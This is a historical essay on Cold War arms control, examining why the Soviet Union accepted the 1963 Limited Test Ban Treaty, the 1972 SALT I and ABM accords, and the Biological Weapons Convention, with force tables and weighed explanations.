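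Better written terms therefore cannot explain why Moscow accepted in 1963 what it had refused in 1962. The Americans may have made a better offer in private. The memorandum of August 1963 mentions a conversation in which Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, and Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, discussed a partial ban with the Soviet ambassador. According to one record, Thompson suggested a tacit understanding that the United States would hold back on underground tests unless the Soviets overdid theirs. According to another, this was only something the Americans *could* suggest. If Thompson did suggest it, Khrushchev had reason to hope for something close to the suspension of underground tests that he had asked for in November 1961. The official who compared the two records thought the point "most significant" but could not settle it.

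### Fear, trust and a failed gamble

Many people who lived through the events believed that the Cuban missile crisis had changed both Kennedy and Khrushchev. Goodby said there was "clearly a lot" in the usual theory that coming so close to nuclear war had made them want to act. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the American Atomic Energy Commission at the time, writes in *Kennedy, Khrushchev, and the test ban* that trust between the two leaders began with the peaceful end of the crisis and grew gradually. Wenger and Suri write that both men realised events had almost slipped out of their control. They quote Khrushchev's letter to Kennedy of 26 October 1962, in which he compared the two of them to men pulling on a rope with the knot of war tied in it.

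The documents support this only in part. They show that after the crisis both leaders wanted an agreement and gave it their personal attention. No known record shows Khrushchev telling colleagues to drop his demand on underground tests because of Cuba. The crisis does not come up at all in Telegram 154, although Khrushchev talked that afternoon about Berlin, fertiliser, Stalin and the price of clothes. (That isn't strong evidence against the crisis explanation, since he had little reason to remind Harriman of a retreat.)

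The meeting also suggests that trust was limited. Khrushchev praised Kennedy's speech but said he had seen no deeds to match it, and he found American assurances about spying hard to believe. The treaty suited leaders who still distrusted each other, because each could detect a violation without the other's help.

In the subtitle of *The 1963 nuclear test ban treaty*, Mastny (2008) asks more sceptically whether the treaty was a missed opportunity for détente, a broader relaxation of the Cold War. On 15 July Khrushchev proposed the non-aggression pact, a freeze on military budgets, and inspectors at railway junctions, ports and airfields to guard against surprise attack. Harriman and Hailsham listened politely but kept to the test ban. An essay in The New York Review of Books argues that Kennedy's public hopes for the treaty bore little resemblance to his government's working plans for what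 would follow. If fear of war had been the main motive on both sides, one might expect more interest in the proposals about surprise attack, which had more to do with preventing war than a test ban did.

The crisis may also have changed Khrushchev's calculations, apart from any fear it caused. Wenger and Suri argue that he sent the missiles to Cuba largely to make up for Soviet nuclear inferiority in one move. In August 1962, with the missiles on their way, he could expect to negotiate from a stronger position soon. By 1963 he had lost that hope. A limited treaty that eased relations and slowed some American testing may then have looked better than it had the previous summer. This would explain why he refused the text before the crisis and accepted it afterwards, but we cannot tell from the American documents whether he reasoned this way.

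### China and the spread of the bomb

The quarrel between Moscow and Beijing fits the date of the concession better than the Cuban crisis does. Chinese delegates led by Deng Xiaoping were attacking Soviet policy in talks with Khrushchev's government at about the time Harriman was negotiating the treaty. On 14 June, Rusk had predicted that trouble inside the communist bloc might make Moscow more flexible. Six days later, the British ambassador in Washington said that the chances of a test ban depended on how the Sino-Soviet talks went. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* quotes a cable Harriman sent home on 18 July, setting out what he called "a logical theory". He reasoned that Khrushchev could not get China to join the ban, so he would persuade as many other countries as possible to sign and leave China isolated on an issue that aroused strong feelings in the developing world.

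Harriman's theory is plausible, but it was an American guess about Soviet motives. It is also distinct from the idea that the two superpowers shared a fear of a Chinese bomb. American officials did fear one. Kennedy said in March 1963 that there might be 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, which he called "the greatest possible danger", and China worried him most. His government considered joint military action with Moscow against the Chinese programme, and he told Harriman to sound Khrushchev out.

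When Harriman raised China's bomb, Khrushchev avoided the subject. He looked around the table, asked where China was, and suggested that Harriman go to Peking if he could get a visa. He said that exploding one bomb was very different from building an arsenal, which only the United States and the Soviet Union could afford. He later argued that China would be more restrained once it had nuclear weapons. The records thus support rivalry with China for leadership of the communist movement as a Soviet motive much better than fear of its bomb.

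Moscow had shown more concern about West Germany. Wenger and Suri think the treaty served a common interest in keeping nuclear weapons from both the Germans and the Chinese. Soviet diplomats repeatedly objected to an American plan for a NATO nuclear fleet that might include Germans. According to Burr (2010), in *The Test Ban Challenge*, American officials thought as early as 1958 that Moscow saw a test ban as a way to stop a fourth country from getting the bomb without giving up much itself.

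The terms partly support this. Countries with long experience of testing could continue underground, while a newcomer that signed would have to start with underground tests, which were more expensive. But McNamara had told Kennedy in 1962 that an atmospheric ban would do less to stop the spread of weapons than a ban on all tests. Some of the president's advisers doubted that it would work but thought it worth a try. France and China never signed, and China exploded its first bomb in October 1964. Wang (2020) also disputes the common view that Kennedy pursued the treaty to drive Moscow and Beijing further apart.

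The China and Cuba explanations overlap. The Sino-Soviet quarrel began before the missile crisis, but the crisis made it worse because Chinese leaders accused Khrushchev of giving in to the Americans. Some of the pressure on him in July 1963 may therefore have come indirectly from the crisis.

### Fallout, completed tests and American superiority

Public alarm about fallout explains what the treaty banned better than when it was signed. It kept governments negotiating over tests in the atmosphere when they could have tried to limit missiles or bombers. John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, asked in 1958 whether better weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United States". Campaigners kept up the pressure, and in June 1962 anti-nuclear activists from many countries met in Ghana, where opposition to French tests in the Sahara had merged with the movement against colonial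 rule. Khrushchev told Harriman that a limited ban would satisfy the public about contamination of the air, though he doubted it would stop the arms race.

But the alarm had begun in 1954, and it did not prevent the record number of tests in 1962. The historian Jacob Hamblin concludes from this that governments responded little to scientific evidence of harm, but did respond to the political trouble it caused. His *Two faces of the Limited Test Ban Treaty* describes the tests of 1961 and 1962 as a "last hurrah" before an expected ban.

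The treaty may also have come when it did because both countries had less need to test. In August 1962 both were still testing or preparing to test. By July 1963 the Soviet Union had completed 138 tests in two years, and Khrushchev told Harriman that these were enough to go on building weapons. Carl Kaysen, an aide to Kennedy, reported that the American tests of 1962 had taught scientists something but had "little prospect of affecting the strategic balance". This fits the sceptics' view that states give up what they no longer need. But in June 1963 the US government believed that the Soviet Union was about to resume testing in the atmosphere, so the Soviet military may not have thought it had tested enough.

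The case for parity is weak if parity means equal forces. American scientists had advised in 1958 that a ban would leave their country ahead in nearly every class of nuclear weapon. McNamara said much the same in July 1962, and a year later Kennedy overruled his top general's doubts, saying that an atmospheric ban was "to the advantage of the U.S." The United States wanted the ban partly because it was ahead, and the Soviet Union accepted it without having caught up. Khrushchev told Harriman that the two countries were "more or less equal", and he had made similar claims in 1961 about their ability to damage each other. Rough parity in the ability to retaliate may have made both leaders cautious, but it cannot easily explain why Khrushchev changed his mind between August 1962 and July 1963, since Soviet forces remained weaker throughout.

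Economic pressure had little to do with the treaty. Khrushchev told Harriman that he meant to cut missile spending with or without an agreement and put huge sums into fertiliser plants, and that nobody should think he was short of funds. Underground tests, which the treaty still allowed, also cost more than the atmospheric tests it banned. A change of leaders does not explain the agreement either, because Kennedy, Macmillan and Khrushchev were all in office when Moscow refused the same terms in 1962.

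### What would probably have happened without the crisis

Several conditions for a limited ban did not depend on the Cuban missile crisis. The text already existed, governments could verify compliance without inspectors, and Washington and London had been offering something like it since 1959. Public pressure and Khrushchev's quarrel with Mao would have continued without the crisis. The Soviet Union had also been willing to bargain about tests in more hostile times. *Back from the Brink* (Weil, 2011), an undergraduate thesis on Khrushchev's foreign policy, cites an account of Soviet negotiators being quite accommodating about a test ban during the Berlin crisis that began in 1958.

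Weil nevertheless compares the nuclear balance, Soviet domestic politics, the split with China and several theories of how leaders learn, and concludes that Cuba led Khrushchev to reconsider his beliefs. The change over Berlin is good evidence for this. Disputes over the city had helped to end the moratorium in 1961, and Khrushchev was still pressing the West there in 1962, but in April 1963 he told Harriman that Berlin was no longer a source of trouble. Without the missile crisis, that dispute might well have continued and spoiled another round of talks. Kennedy would also have found it harder to give his speech of 10 June if he had not recently shown that he could stand up to Moscow. West German and French leaders had praised his firmness over Cuba, and he needed Republican votes in the Senate.

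Without the crisis, the three powers would most likely have agreed on a limited ban later, or perhaps not at all. A delay would have been risky. Kennedy was killed in November 1963, and Khrushchev fell from power in October 1964, the same week that China tested its first bomb. Later leaders might have signed the same text, but China would by then have been testing in the atmosphere, which American officials had already identified as a reason to withdraw from a ban. The crisis probably made an agreement in 1963 considerably more likely, by giving both leaders a reason to try again and by easing the dispute over Berlin. It did not solve the problem of inspection, which is why the powers got a limited treaty instead of the comprehensive one they had spent that winter trying to negotiate. Fear alone was not enough to produce a treaty, since the earlier U-2 affair and Berlin crisis had set the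 same talks back.

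## SALT I and the ABM Treaty of 1972: whether parity made agreement possible

The test ban left the United States and the Soviet Union free to build as many missiles as they liked. They first agreed to limit them on 26 May 1972, when President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two accords in Moscow. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty indefinitely restricted defences against missiles, and the Interim Agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years. Together they are usually called SALT I, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, and both took effect on 3 October. Since the test ban, the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in long-range missiles, and many scholars think it would not have signed otherwise.

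### Missiles, defences and multiple warheads

The talks were about strategic weapons, which each country could use to strike the other's homeland. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) flies from a launcher on land, usually an underground silo, to a target thousands of miles away. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) is harder to destroy in a surprise attack, because the enemy must find the submarine first. Both countries also had long-range bombers, which SALT I did not limit.

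An ABM system tracks incoming warheads by radar and fires interceptors to destroy them. Schelling and other arms control theorists thought such defences dangerous. A country might be tempted to strike first if it could shoot down the few missiles its enemy had left afterwards, and the enemy would build more missiles to make sure that some got through. The Soviet Union had a small system around Moscow. The American plan, called Safeguard, allowed for up to 12 sites.

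Some newer missiles carried multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), warheads that could each hit a different target. The United States put its first MIRVed ICBMs on alert in August 1970. In March 1971 it sent the first Poseidon missiles to sea, each able to carry up to ten warheads. Once one side had MIRVs, its number of launchers was a much poorer measure of how many targets it could destroy.

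### When the Soviet Union caught up

Norris and Cochran's *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces, 1946-1989* estimates both arsenals at the end of each year. Its warhead totals include the weapons on bombers.

| Year | US ICBMs | Soviet ICBMs | US SLBMs | Soviet SLBMs | US warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 203 | 30 | 144 | 72 | 3,451 | 481 |
| 1963 | 597 | 80 | 160 | 72 | 4,050 | 589 |
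| 1964 | 907 | 180 | 320 | 72 | 4,654 | 771 |
| 1965 | 854 | 225 | 384 | 75 | 4,703 | 829 |
| 1966 | 1,004 | 333 | 560 | 78 | 5,040 | 954 |
| 1967 | 1,054 | 701 | 656 | 87 | 5,330 | 1,349 |
| 1968 | 1,054 | 909 | 656 | 138 | 5,221 | 1,605 |
| 1969 | 1,054 | 1,053 | 656 | 221 | 4,986 | 1,815 |
| 1970 | 1,054 | 1,361 | 656 | 317 | 5,239 | 2,216 |
| 1971 | 1,054 | 1,511 | 656 | 407 | 6,340 | 2,441 |
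| 1972 | 1,054 | 1,547 | 656 | 503 | 7,873 | 2,573 |

The Soviet government published almost nothing about its forces, so the Soviet columns come mainly from American intelligence, but the trend is clear. The United States stopped adding launchers in 1967, five years before any agreement required it to. The Soviet Union matched the United States in ICBMs at the end of 1969, and a year later it trailed by only 32 missiles in ICBMs and SLBMs combined. It never came close in warheads, and the American lead began to widen again in 1971 as the United States put MIRVs on more of its missiles.

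### From Johnson's freeze to the accord of May 1971

In January 1964 President Lyndon Johnson proposed a freeze on both countries' strategic forces. The United States then had about seven times as many ICBMs as the Soviet Union, so a freeze would have made Soviet inferiority permanent, and Moscow did not take up the proposal. Morriss (1990) thinks the humiliation over Cuba gave Soviet leaders a strong reason to build up quickly (*Russia, the Soviet Union and Arms Control, 1899-1987*, a master's thesis on Soviet motives). If so, the missile crisis delayed any limit on missiles, even though it helped bring about the test ban.

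By the mid-1960s Johnson mainly wanted to avoid a race in missile defences. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* explains that Johnson was already paying for the Vietnam War and a large social programme, but feared that conservatives would punish him if he held back and the Soviet Union did not. The Soviet government at first rebuffed him. He discussed the subject in general terms with the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, and in July 1968 he announced that the two governments would begin talks. The next month Soviet forces invaded Czechoslovakia, and Johnson left office before the talks started.

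Nixon became president in January 1969 and took most of the year to prepare for the talks. The State Department's history lists two of the obstacles: a controversy over MIRVs and the SS-9 (a very large Soviet ICBM), and a possible conflict between the talks and the American ABM programme. Negotiators met in Helsinki on 17 November 1969.

In April 1970 the Americans proposed limiting each country to one or two ABM sites, and the Soviet side accepted the principle at once. But Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger also wanted to halt the Soviet build-up of offensive missiles, and they planned to trade Safeguard, the American ABM system, for it. In December Moscow formally proposed concluding an ABM agreement first and leaving offensive missiles for later, which would have let it keep building them.

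*Nixon and Arms Control*, by Garrity and Mahan, reconstructs the next five months from Nixon's secret recordings. On 9 January 1971 Kissinger went to the Soviet embassy and offered Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin an ABM agreement if Moscow would start no new ICBMs while the two sides negotiated a fuller limit. In early February Dobrynin confirmed that the Politburo, the Soviet ruling committee, accepted this in principle, although it still preferred to deal with ABMs alone. A Communist Party congress then occupied the Soviet leaders, and it was late April before Kissinger could tell Nixon that Moscow had accepted the main terms.

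Because of the secrecy, the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, knew nothing of the offer when his Soviet counterpart, Vladimir Semenov, described its terms to him on a boat trip. The State Department's Office of the Historian preserves the telephone call in which Kissinger complained to Dobrynin about this.

On 20 May both governments announced that they would work on an ABM agreement and, alongside it, agree on "certain measures" to limit offensive weapons. Moscow's decisive concession was to give up its demand to deal with ABMs alone. The State Department's *SALT I, 1969–1972* also ends its chapter on the "breakthrough" at that date.

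Nixon's officials made the concession sound larger than it was. Smith later wrote that the Soviets had insisted from the beginning on linking defensive and offensive limits, and had only partly abandoned the link in late 1970. Washington had also given ground, having first wanted one comprehensive agreement with ceilings on both kinds of weapon. When Nixon told his cabinet about the deal, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird apparently pointed out that in their letters the leaders had promised a "treaty" on ABMs but only an "agreement" on missiles.

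The accord was so vague that the two sides needed another year to turn it into a text. They disagreed about whether to negotiate the two parts together or one after the other, when the freeze should begin, how many ABM sites to allow, and whether to include submarines. Kissinger flew secretly to Moscow in April 1972 to rescue the talks, and was still settling details after Nixon arrived there in May.

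### What the two governments signed

The ABM Treaty limited each country to two missile-defense sites, one of them around its capital, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one. Neither side could defend its whole territory, so each remained vulnerable to retaliation.

The Interim Agreement banned new ICBM silos. According to *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020), it held the Soviet Union to 1,618 ICBMs and 740 SLBMs. The United States kept the 1,054 ICBMs and 656 SLBMs it already had. Either country could have more SLBMs (up to 950 for the Soviet Union and 710 for the United States) if it dismantled older launchers. In total, the Soviet Union could have 2,358 launchers and the United States 1,710, a Soviet advantage of about 38%. The State Department presented the agreement as a limited stopgap until the two sides could negotiate a fuller treaty.

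Neither accord needed inspectors. Edelman, in an essay for CSBA, credits spy planes and satellites with making the agreements of the 1970s possible, after Soviet objections to inspection had blocked earlier ones. Silos and submarines are large enough to count from above, but warheads are not, and Norris and Cochran note that even American intelligence was unsure how many each MIRVed Soviet ICBM carried. A limit on launchers was therefore easier to verify, but that was not the only reason the agreement left out MIRVs. Nixon and Kissinger had also rejected a ban on testing and deploying them, which some American officials and outside experts wanted.

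### What parity has to mean

Morriss makes the strongest claim for parity. The thesis compares six possible influences on Soviet policy from Lenin to Gorbachev: the military balance, the economy, domestic politics, propaganda, fear of nuclear war, and China. It concludes that parity was the necessary condition for Moscow to sign meaningful agreements. When Soviet forces were inferior, Moscow would negotiate while it built them up. Morriss cites three specialists on Soviet policy, Clemens, Payne and Holloway, who also thought Moscow would not negotiate about strategic weapons until it reached parity.

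The date of parity depends on what one counts:

| Measure | When the Soviet Union drew level |
|---|---|
| ICBMs | End of 1969 |
| ICBMs and SLBMs | Around the start of 1971 |
| All missiles and long-range bombers | Around the end of 1971 |
| Warheads | Not by 1972, when the United States had three times as many |

Parity in retaliation, which does not require equal numbers, came earlier than most of these. Cameron writes that by the time of the test ban Kennedy realised that an American first strike could not meaningfully limit the damage from a Soviet reply. If that was already true in 1963, parity in retaliation cannot by itself explain why Moscow ignored a freeze in 1964 and accepted one in 1971. Parity in warheads did not exist, so it cannot explain the change either.

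The claim that parity made agreement possible is strongest if parity means rough equality in missile numbers. When the Politburo accepted Kissinger's offer in principle in February 1971, the Soviet Union had about 98% as many long-range missiles as the United States. Brezhnev's public statements also fit the claim, since his demands changed along with the missile count. In 1966 he told a party congress that Soviet security required better nuclear missiles. In March 1971 he told the next congress that talks could succeed only if both sides' security received equal consideration and "no one seeks unilateral advantages".

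Even so, Soviet leaders may not have thought they had reached parity. They also worried about American aircraft in Europe that could reach Soviet territory, which Washington refused to count. They had agreed to talks in 1968, when they had only about three-fifths as many missiles as the United States. Morriss can explain this as an inferior power buying time. But then Moscow's agreement to negotiate is no evidence of whether it was ready to sign, and nobody can know whether it was buying time or seeking a deal until the talks end.

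Morriss defines parity as approximate equivalence between military forces "regardless of the specific composition". This definition is reasonable, since Soviet numbers and American technology could offset each other, but it makes the theory hard to disprove. Anyone who wants to find parity in 1972 can set 648 extra Soviet launchers against 5,300 extra American warheads and call the result even. A real test requires choosing the measure of parity before looking at whether the states signed.

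The claim also depends on what counts as a "meaningful" agreement. Moscow signed the test ban in 1963, when it had about a seventh as many warheads as the United States, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, before it had caught up on any of the measures in the table. Morriss treats the test ban as largely symbolic. Parity may still have been necessary for an agreement that limited the missiles themselves, but that is a much narrower claim, and SALT I is almost the only evidence for it up to that time.

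Bonin's *Balance of Threat, Balance of Mind* (2016) compares pairs of nuclear rivals since 1949 and concludes that the balance of forces matters, but that its effect depends on how hostile the rivals are and whether they think alike about what nuclear weapons are for. India and Pakistan have roughly equal nuclear forces but have agreed on little beyond confidence-building measures. This is evidence that parity is not sufficient for agreement, but it doesn't show whether Moscow would have signed in 1972 without parity.

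The direction of change probably mattered as much as the balance at any one time. Nixon wrote to Kissinger that the Soviets had "closed the gap" and were still building. Kissinger feared that their heavy ICBMs might eventually give them the ability to destroy American forces in a first strike. Much like Japan in 1921, the United States expected its relative strength to decline without a freeze. Moscow had less left to build by 1971, when much of its programme was complete, than in 1964, when a freeze would have stopped a programme that had hardly begun. It added 308 ICBMs in 1970, 150 in 1971 and 36 in 1972, though some of this slowdown probably reflects decisions from before the accord, since silos take a long time to construct.

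All this applies much more to the Interim Agreement than to the ABM Treaty. The two countries were not equal in missile defence, where Safeguard was, at least on paper, far more capable than the Soviet system. Moscow wanted to stop American defences because it feared the American lead in them, and Washington wanted to stop Soviet missiles for the same reason. Such a trade requires each side to have something the other fears, but the sides need not be equal in anything.

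### Congress and Vietnam

Nixon came to office intending to build an ABM system, and in March 1969 Laird proposed the 12-site Safeguard plan. In August the Senate split 50–50 on money for its first phase, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie in favour. Maurer shows that the vote led Laird and his deputy, David Packard, to conclude by the autumn that Congress would not pay for the full system any time soon. They began to support a strict treaty that would limit the Soviet Union to two sites, the number Congress had approved. The State Department and the arms control agency already wanted low limits or a complete ban, so the main factions in Washington now favoured similar terms for opposite reasons.

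This sequence is well documented, and it preceded the American proposal of April 1970 by eight months. It explains the low ABM limits better than parity does. The narrow vote may also have helped. If the Senate had killed Safeguard, Moscow would have had less reason to give up anything in exchange for a limit on it. Nixon made this argument to senators in 1971, when he told them not to undercut him by opposing the programme. But if Safeguard had passed easily, Laird would have had no reason to want the limit.

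Opposition to ABMs was part of a wider reaction against the Vietnam War. Cameron describes this reaction as a revolt against containing communism by military means, and quotes Nixon wondering shortly before the summit "whether the Americans give a damn anymore". The reaction resembles exhaustion, although the war was still going on. It made new weapons hard to fund, so a negotiated limit was the best available way to slow the Soviet build-up. Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator who had supported Nixon on defence, complained that the president had given away too much. Nixon privately shared many of Jackson's doubts, but could not expect Congress to pay for matching Soviet numbers.

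Nixon also needed a political success. He and Kissinger had first hoped to use the prospect of arms talks to get Moscow to put pressure on North Vietnam. By late 1970 this had failed, and an election was two years away. In the recordings Nixon often dismisses the military value of an agreement, but he envied the political credit Kennedy had won with the test ban. He predicted that SALT would have "a hell of an effect on this town". On 19 May 1971, the day before the announcement, the Senate rejected a proposal to halve the number of American troops in Europe. Nixon did not try to sway the vote by revealing the accord, which suggests he wanted to announce it to a larger audience.

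### Soviet money, trade and China

The Soviet Union spent about 12% of its national output on its armed forces, according to CIA estimates that Morriss reports. Brezhnev said in March 1971 that a good result in the talks would free substantial resources for constructive purposes. Soviet leaders also wanted Western technology and credit. In November Georgi Arbatov, a prominent Soviet commentator, wrote that the low level of trade with the United States was not normal, and in December *Pravda* reported contracts with American companies worth $125 million.

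Most of the evidence about trade, however, dates from after the decisive concession, and the agreement did not bring savings. Soviet military spending kept growing at 4 to 5% a year through the 1970s, about as fast as the economy. Morriss concludes that money contributed to the Soviet decision but did not determine it, which seems right. Morriss elsewhere calls economic pressure a "sufficient condition", but the pressure was persistent and agreements were rare. Trade better explains why Moscow wanted friendlier relations generally, with SALT as either a condition for them or a symbol of them.

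Nixon's overtures to China are a popular explanation for Soviet flexibility. Soviet leaders had reason to worry, because their troops had fought Chinese troops on the border in 1969 and a friendship between Washington and Beijing would leave the Soviet Union facing both. On 20 April 1971 Kissinger told Nixon that "we can whipsaw the two of them if we play it boldly".

The dates do not support a large role for the opening to China in the concession itself. The Politburo had agreed in principle in early February, when, according to Cameron, Nixon's contacts with Beijing had made no progress. Cameron thinks this was one reason the White House pushed harder on SALT, because it needed a breakthrough somewhere. Nixon did not announce his visit to China until July, two months after the accord. The opening could still have encouraged Moscow to finish the text, and Kissinger, in *Foreword to Soviet-American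 Relations*, places the Soviet agreement to a summit in October 1971, after that announcement. Moscow's fear of China was much older and may have made it more willing to deal from the start.

Kissinger could also use the talks on the status of Berlin as pressure. Moscow wanted an agreement there, and he was prepared to delay the talks until it moved on SALT. After the accord, he told the American ambassador to drag the Berlin talks out. Nobody has shown that this changed a Soviet decision, but it at least concerned something Moscow was asking for at the time.

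Neither a change of leaders nor a recent crisis brought about the talks. Johnson had already arranged them, and Nixon was at first keener on missile defence than Johnson had been. The two governments did address the danger of accidental war, but in separate agreements of September 1971, one of which modernised the hotline.

### Limits as a way to compete

Maurer argues that much of the American government saw SALT as a way to gain an advantage over the Soviet Union. In May 1969 Kissinger wrote to Nixon that an agreement might preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best". Laird and Packard believed that American electronics, computing and precision manufacturing would eventually produce far better missile defences than Soviet industry. They accepted low limits on these defences only because Congress would not pay for more.

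Their later behaviour is good evidence for this. In 1970 the Senate seemed willing to pay for more sites if they protected only missile fields. The Defense Department then decided that the United States should have four ABM sites for every Soviet one, even though Moscow had already accepted equal numbers. American negotiators spent most of a year on this demand and a fallback of two to one. Laird and Packard next proposed placing short-range interceptors beside every American ICBM silo, thousands in all, while the Soviet Union kept only its system around Moscow. Nixon and Kissinger refused because they thought Moscow would sign only equal limits on ABMs.

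The Defense Department won less visible terms instead. The treaty let both countries keep testing ABM components at specified ranges and did not ban research into more exotic defences. It also let either country withdraw if its "supreme interests" required it, a clause the Soviet delegates thought unnecessary. Supporters of stable deterrence could regard the treaty as permanent, while Laird and Packard could regard it as a pause until Congress was willing to spend more. Maurer thinks these different time horizons made the compromise possible in Washington.

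The same reasoning helps to explain why Nixon could accept fewer launchers. The United States was putting more warheads on each missile, so it could expand its arsenal without building new silos. It also went ahead with a new ICBM, the Trident submarine missile and the B-1 bomber. Laird insisted on such programmes as a condition of his support, partly to reassure allies who relied on American nuclear protection. SALT I thus moved the competition from launcher numbers, where the Soviet Union was gaining, towards technology, where the United States was ahead.

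This argument is compatible with a modest version of the parity explanation. Moscow got the larger number of launchers and formal recognition as an equal, which Cameron, citing the historian Vladislav Zubok, includes among its main aims. Washington got a limit on Soviet launchers and kept its lead in warheads. Both could think they had done well because they valued different things and neither knew how long the other's advantage would last. The Soviet Union soon developed MIRVs. By the end of 1977, the year the Interim Agreement expired, it had 4,242 warheads and the United States had 10,810. Negotiators were by then trying to limit MIRVed missiles in SALT II, which never entered into force.

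## The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972: giving up a weapon judged to be of little use

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened the Biological Weapons Convention for signature on 10 April 1972, about six weeks before Nixon and Brezhnev signed the SALT accords. The convention forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins as weapons and requires them to destroy any they have. Unlike SALT, which only capped missiles, it abolished a whole class of weapon, at least on paper. Nixon had decided in 1969 to give up the American stocks, without asking for anything in return, after a review found little military use for them. The convention is therefore a good test of the sceptics' view that states ban only the weapons they can do without.

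### From a ban on use to a ban on possession

The Geneva Protocol of 17 June 1925 had already prohibited the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war, but it let states keep making and storing them. Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, explains that the Protocol worked like a contract. The parties bound themselves only towards one another, and a state attacked with these weapons could reply in kind. Several governments spelled out that right when they joined. The United States signed, but the Senate did not approve the Protocol.

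A ban on possession looked much harder to achieve. In 1920 military advisers to the League of Nations had said that banning laboratory research was out of the question, and diplomats were starting to notice that many war gases also had commercial uses. After the Second World War, governments usually discussed chemical and biological weapons together, as part of plans for general disarmament that failed.

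Britain proposed to deal with biological and chemical weapons separately. Hansard (1968) records Fred Mulley, the minister responsible for disarmament, telling Parliament that strengthening the Protocol should be a priority now that the Non-Proliferation Treaty was complete. He presented a working paper on germ warfare in Geneva that August and a draft convention on 10 July 1969. In Hansard (1969), he explained that progress would be quickest on biological weapons and that chemical weapons could come later.

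The motives behind the British proposal are disputed. Disarmament Insight's *How arms control's past shapes its future* (2008) reports a talk by Susan Wright, a historian who had worked in the British and American archives. Wright stressed a secret report by the strategist Hedley Bull, who ran the Foreign Office's arms control unit for two years from 1965. Bull advised that biological weapons were not really useful. Britain could renounce them without changing the balance with the Warsaw Pact. An anonymous commenter below the article, who seems to know the files well, doubts that the report led directly to the proposal and says that Britain mainly wanted to keep disarmament moving. Both accounts may be right, since a government looking for something to propose will tend to pick a weapon it has little use for.

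### What the American review found

In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), Nixon recalled that the subject had been "taboo" when he sat on Eisenhower's National Security Council. His own administration took it up within months of taking office. According to declassified papers in Wampler's *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (2001), Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for a review on 30 April 1969 because he expected growing criticism of the American programmes. Morton Halperin, Schelling's co-author in 1961 and by then on Kissinger's staff, supported him. On 28 May Kissinger ordered the study, National Security Study Memorandum 59 (NSSM 59). The State and Defense departments, the arms control agency, the intelligence agencies and the president's science advisers took part.

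Several controversies gave Laird good reason to expect criticism, though all of them were about chemicals rather than germs. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died in Utah after the army tested nerve gas at its Dugway Proving Ground. In February 1969, according to a chronology by CBW Events, an NBC television programme on chemical weapons made Congressman Richard McCarthy realise how little Congress knew about them. Nerve gas escaped on Okinawa that summer, and American forces in Vietnam were using tear gas and herbicides.

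The National Security Council staff summarized the main findings on biological weapons for a meeting on 30 October. A small amount of a biological agent could infect hundreds of square miles, but commanders could neither predict its effects nor confine them. Biological weapons would probably be redundant in an all-out nuclear war. The staff concluded that lethal agents had "no clearly defined military utility". Agents that only made people ill might help against an unprepared enemy that could not retaliate, but would be of little use otherwise.

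Biological weapons were no better as a deterrent. A country might not know for some time that it had been attacked, or by whom, and any germs it used in retaliation would take more time to work. The staff thought that a secret attack on the American population was possible, but that only public health measures and perhaps better warning devices could do much about it.

The review offered four choices: keep a full capability, keep only incapacitating agents, do research for both attack and defence, or do research for defence alone. Every agency favoured the last except the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. In choosing it, Nixon sided with his defence secretary, Laird, whose office had recommended it. Time's *Defense* nevertheless reported that the Pentagon wanted to match the Soviet capability and that Nixon had rebuffed the generals.

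The staff rejected the other choices because they would do serious political damage and no military advantage would make up for it. The same study covered chemical weapons, which helps show how much each reason mattered.

| | Biological weapons | Lethal chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Effects | Delayed, unpredictable, over a huge area | Rapid, suited to a battlefield |
| Value in retaliation | Too slow to help | Would force the attacker's troops into masks and protective clothing too |
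| Recent accidents in the news | None comparable | Utah and Okinawa |
| Decision of November 1969 | Renounce completely and dispose of stocks | Keep for deterrence and retaliation |

Public protest, mainly about chemical weapons, led the United States government to review the subject in 1969. The government renounced biological weapons because it judged them to be of little military use.

The summary contained little about proliferation. The staff noted that biological agents were relatively cheap and that almost any industrial country could make them, but did not point out that this gave a nuclear superpower a reason to want nobody to have them. Kissinger came closer to making that point in 1971, when he told Nixon that a treaty would bind other countries to a policy the United States had already adopted.

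The reviewers argued that a country with nuclear weapons had little need for biological ones, not that biological weapons would fail to work, and a country without a nuclear arsenal might judge differently. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, the American programme had just succeeded after 25 years, with five kinds of microbe and two toxins ready for use in bomblets and spray tanks. In 1964 a retired general who had run the programme claimed that spreading brucellosis bacteria over the Soviet Union could stop an invasion of Western Europe.

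On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would renounce every form of biological warfare, confine its research to defence and support the principles of the British draft. He promised to send the Geneva Protocol to the Senate. In public he spoke of "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". The secret order, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), still allowed research into offensive uses if defence required it. In February 1970 Nixon extended the ban to toxins, the poisons that living organisms produce.

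### Moscow accepts a separate treaty

The Soviet Union had proposed a different treaty in September 1969, covering both chemical and biological weapons. Its delegates argued that the Geneva Protocol had treated the two kinds of weapon together and that a ban on biological weapons alone might intensify the chemical arms race. Many non-aligned countries agreed. American diplomats replied that many states kept chemical weapons as a deterrent and would not give them up without reliable verification. They also argued that nobody had used biological weapons in modern war, overlooking Japan's attacks on Chinese towns in the Second World War. The negotiators in Geneva made no progress on this disagreement in 1970.

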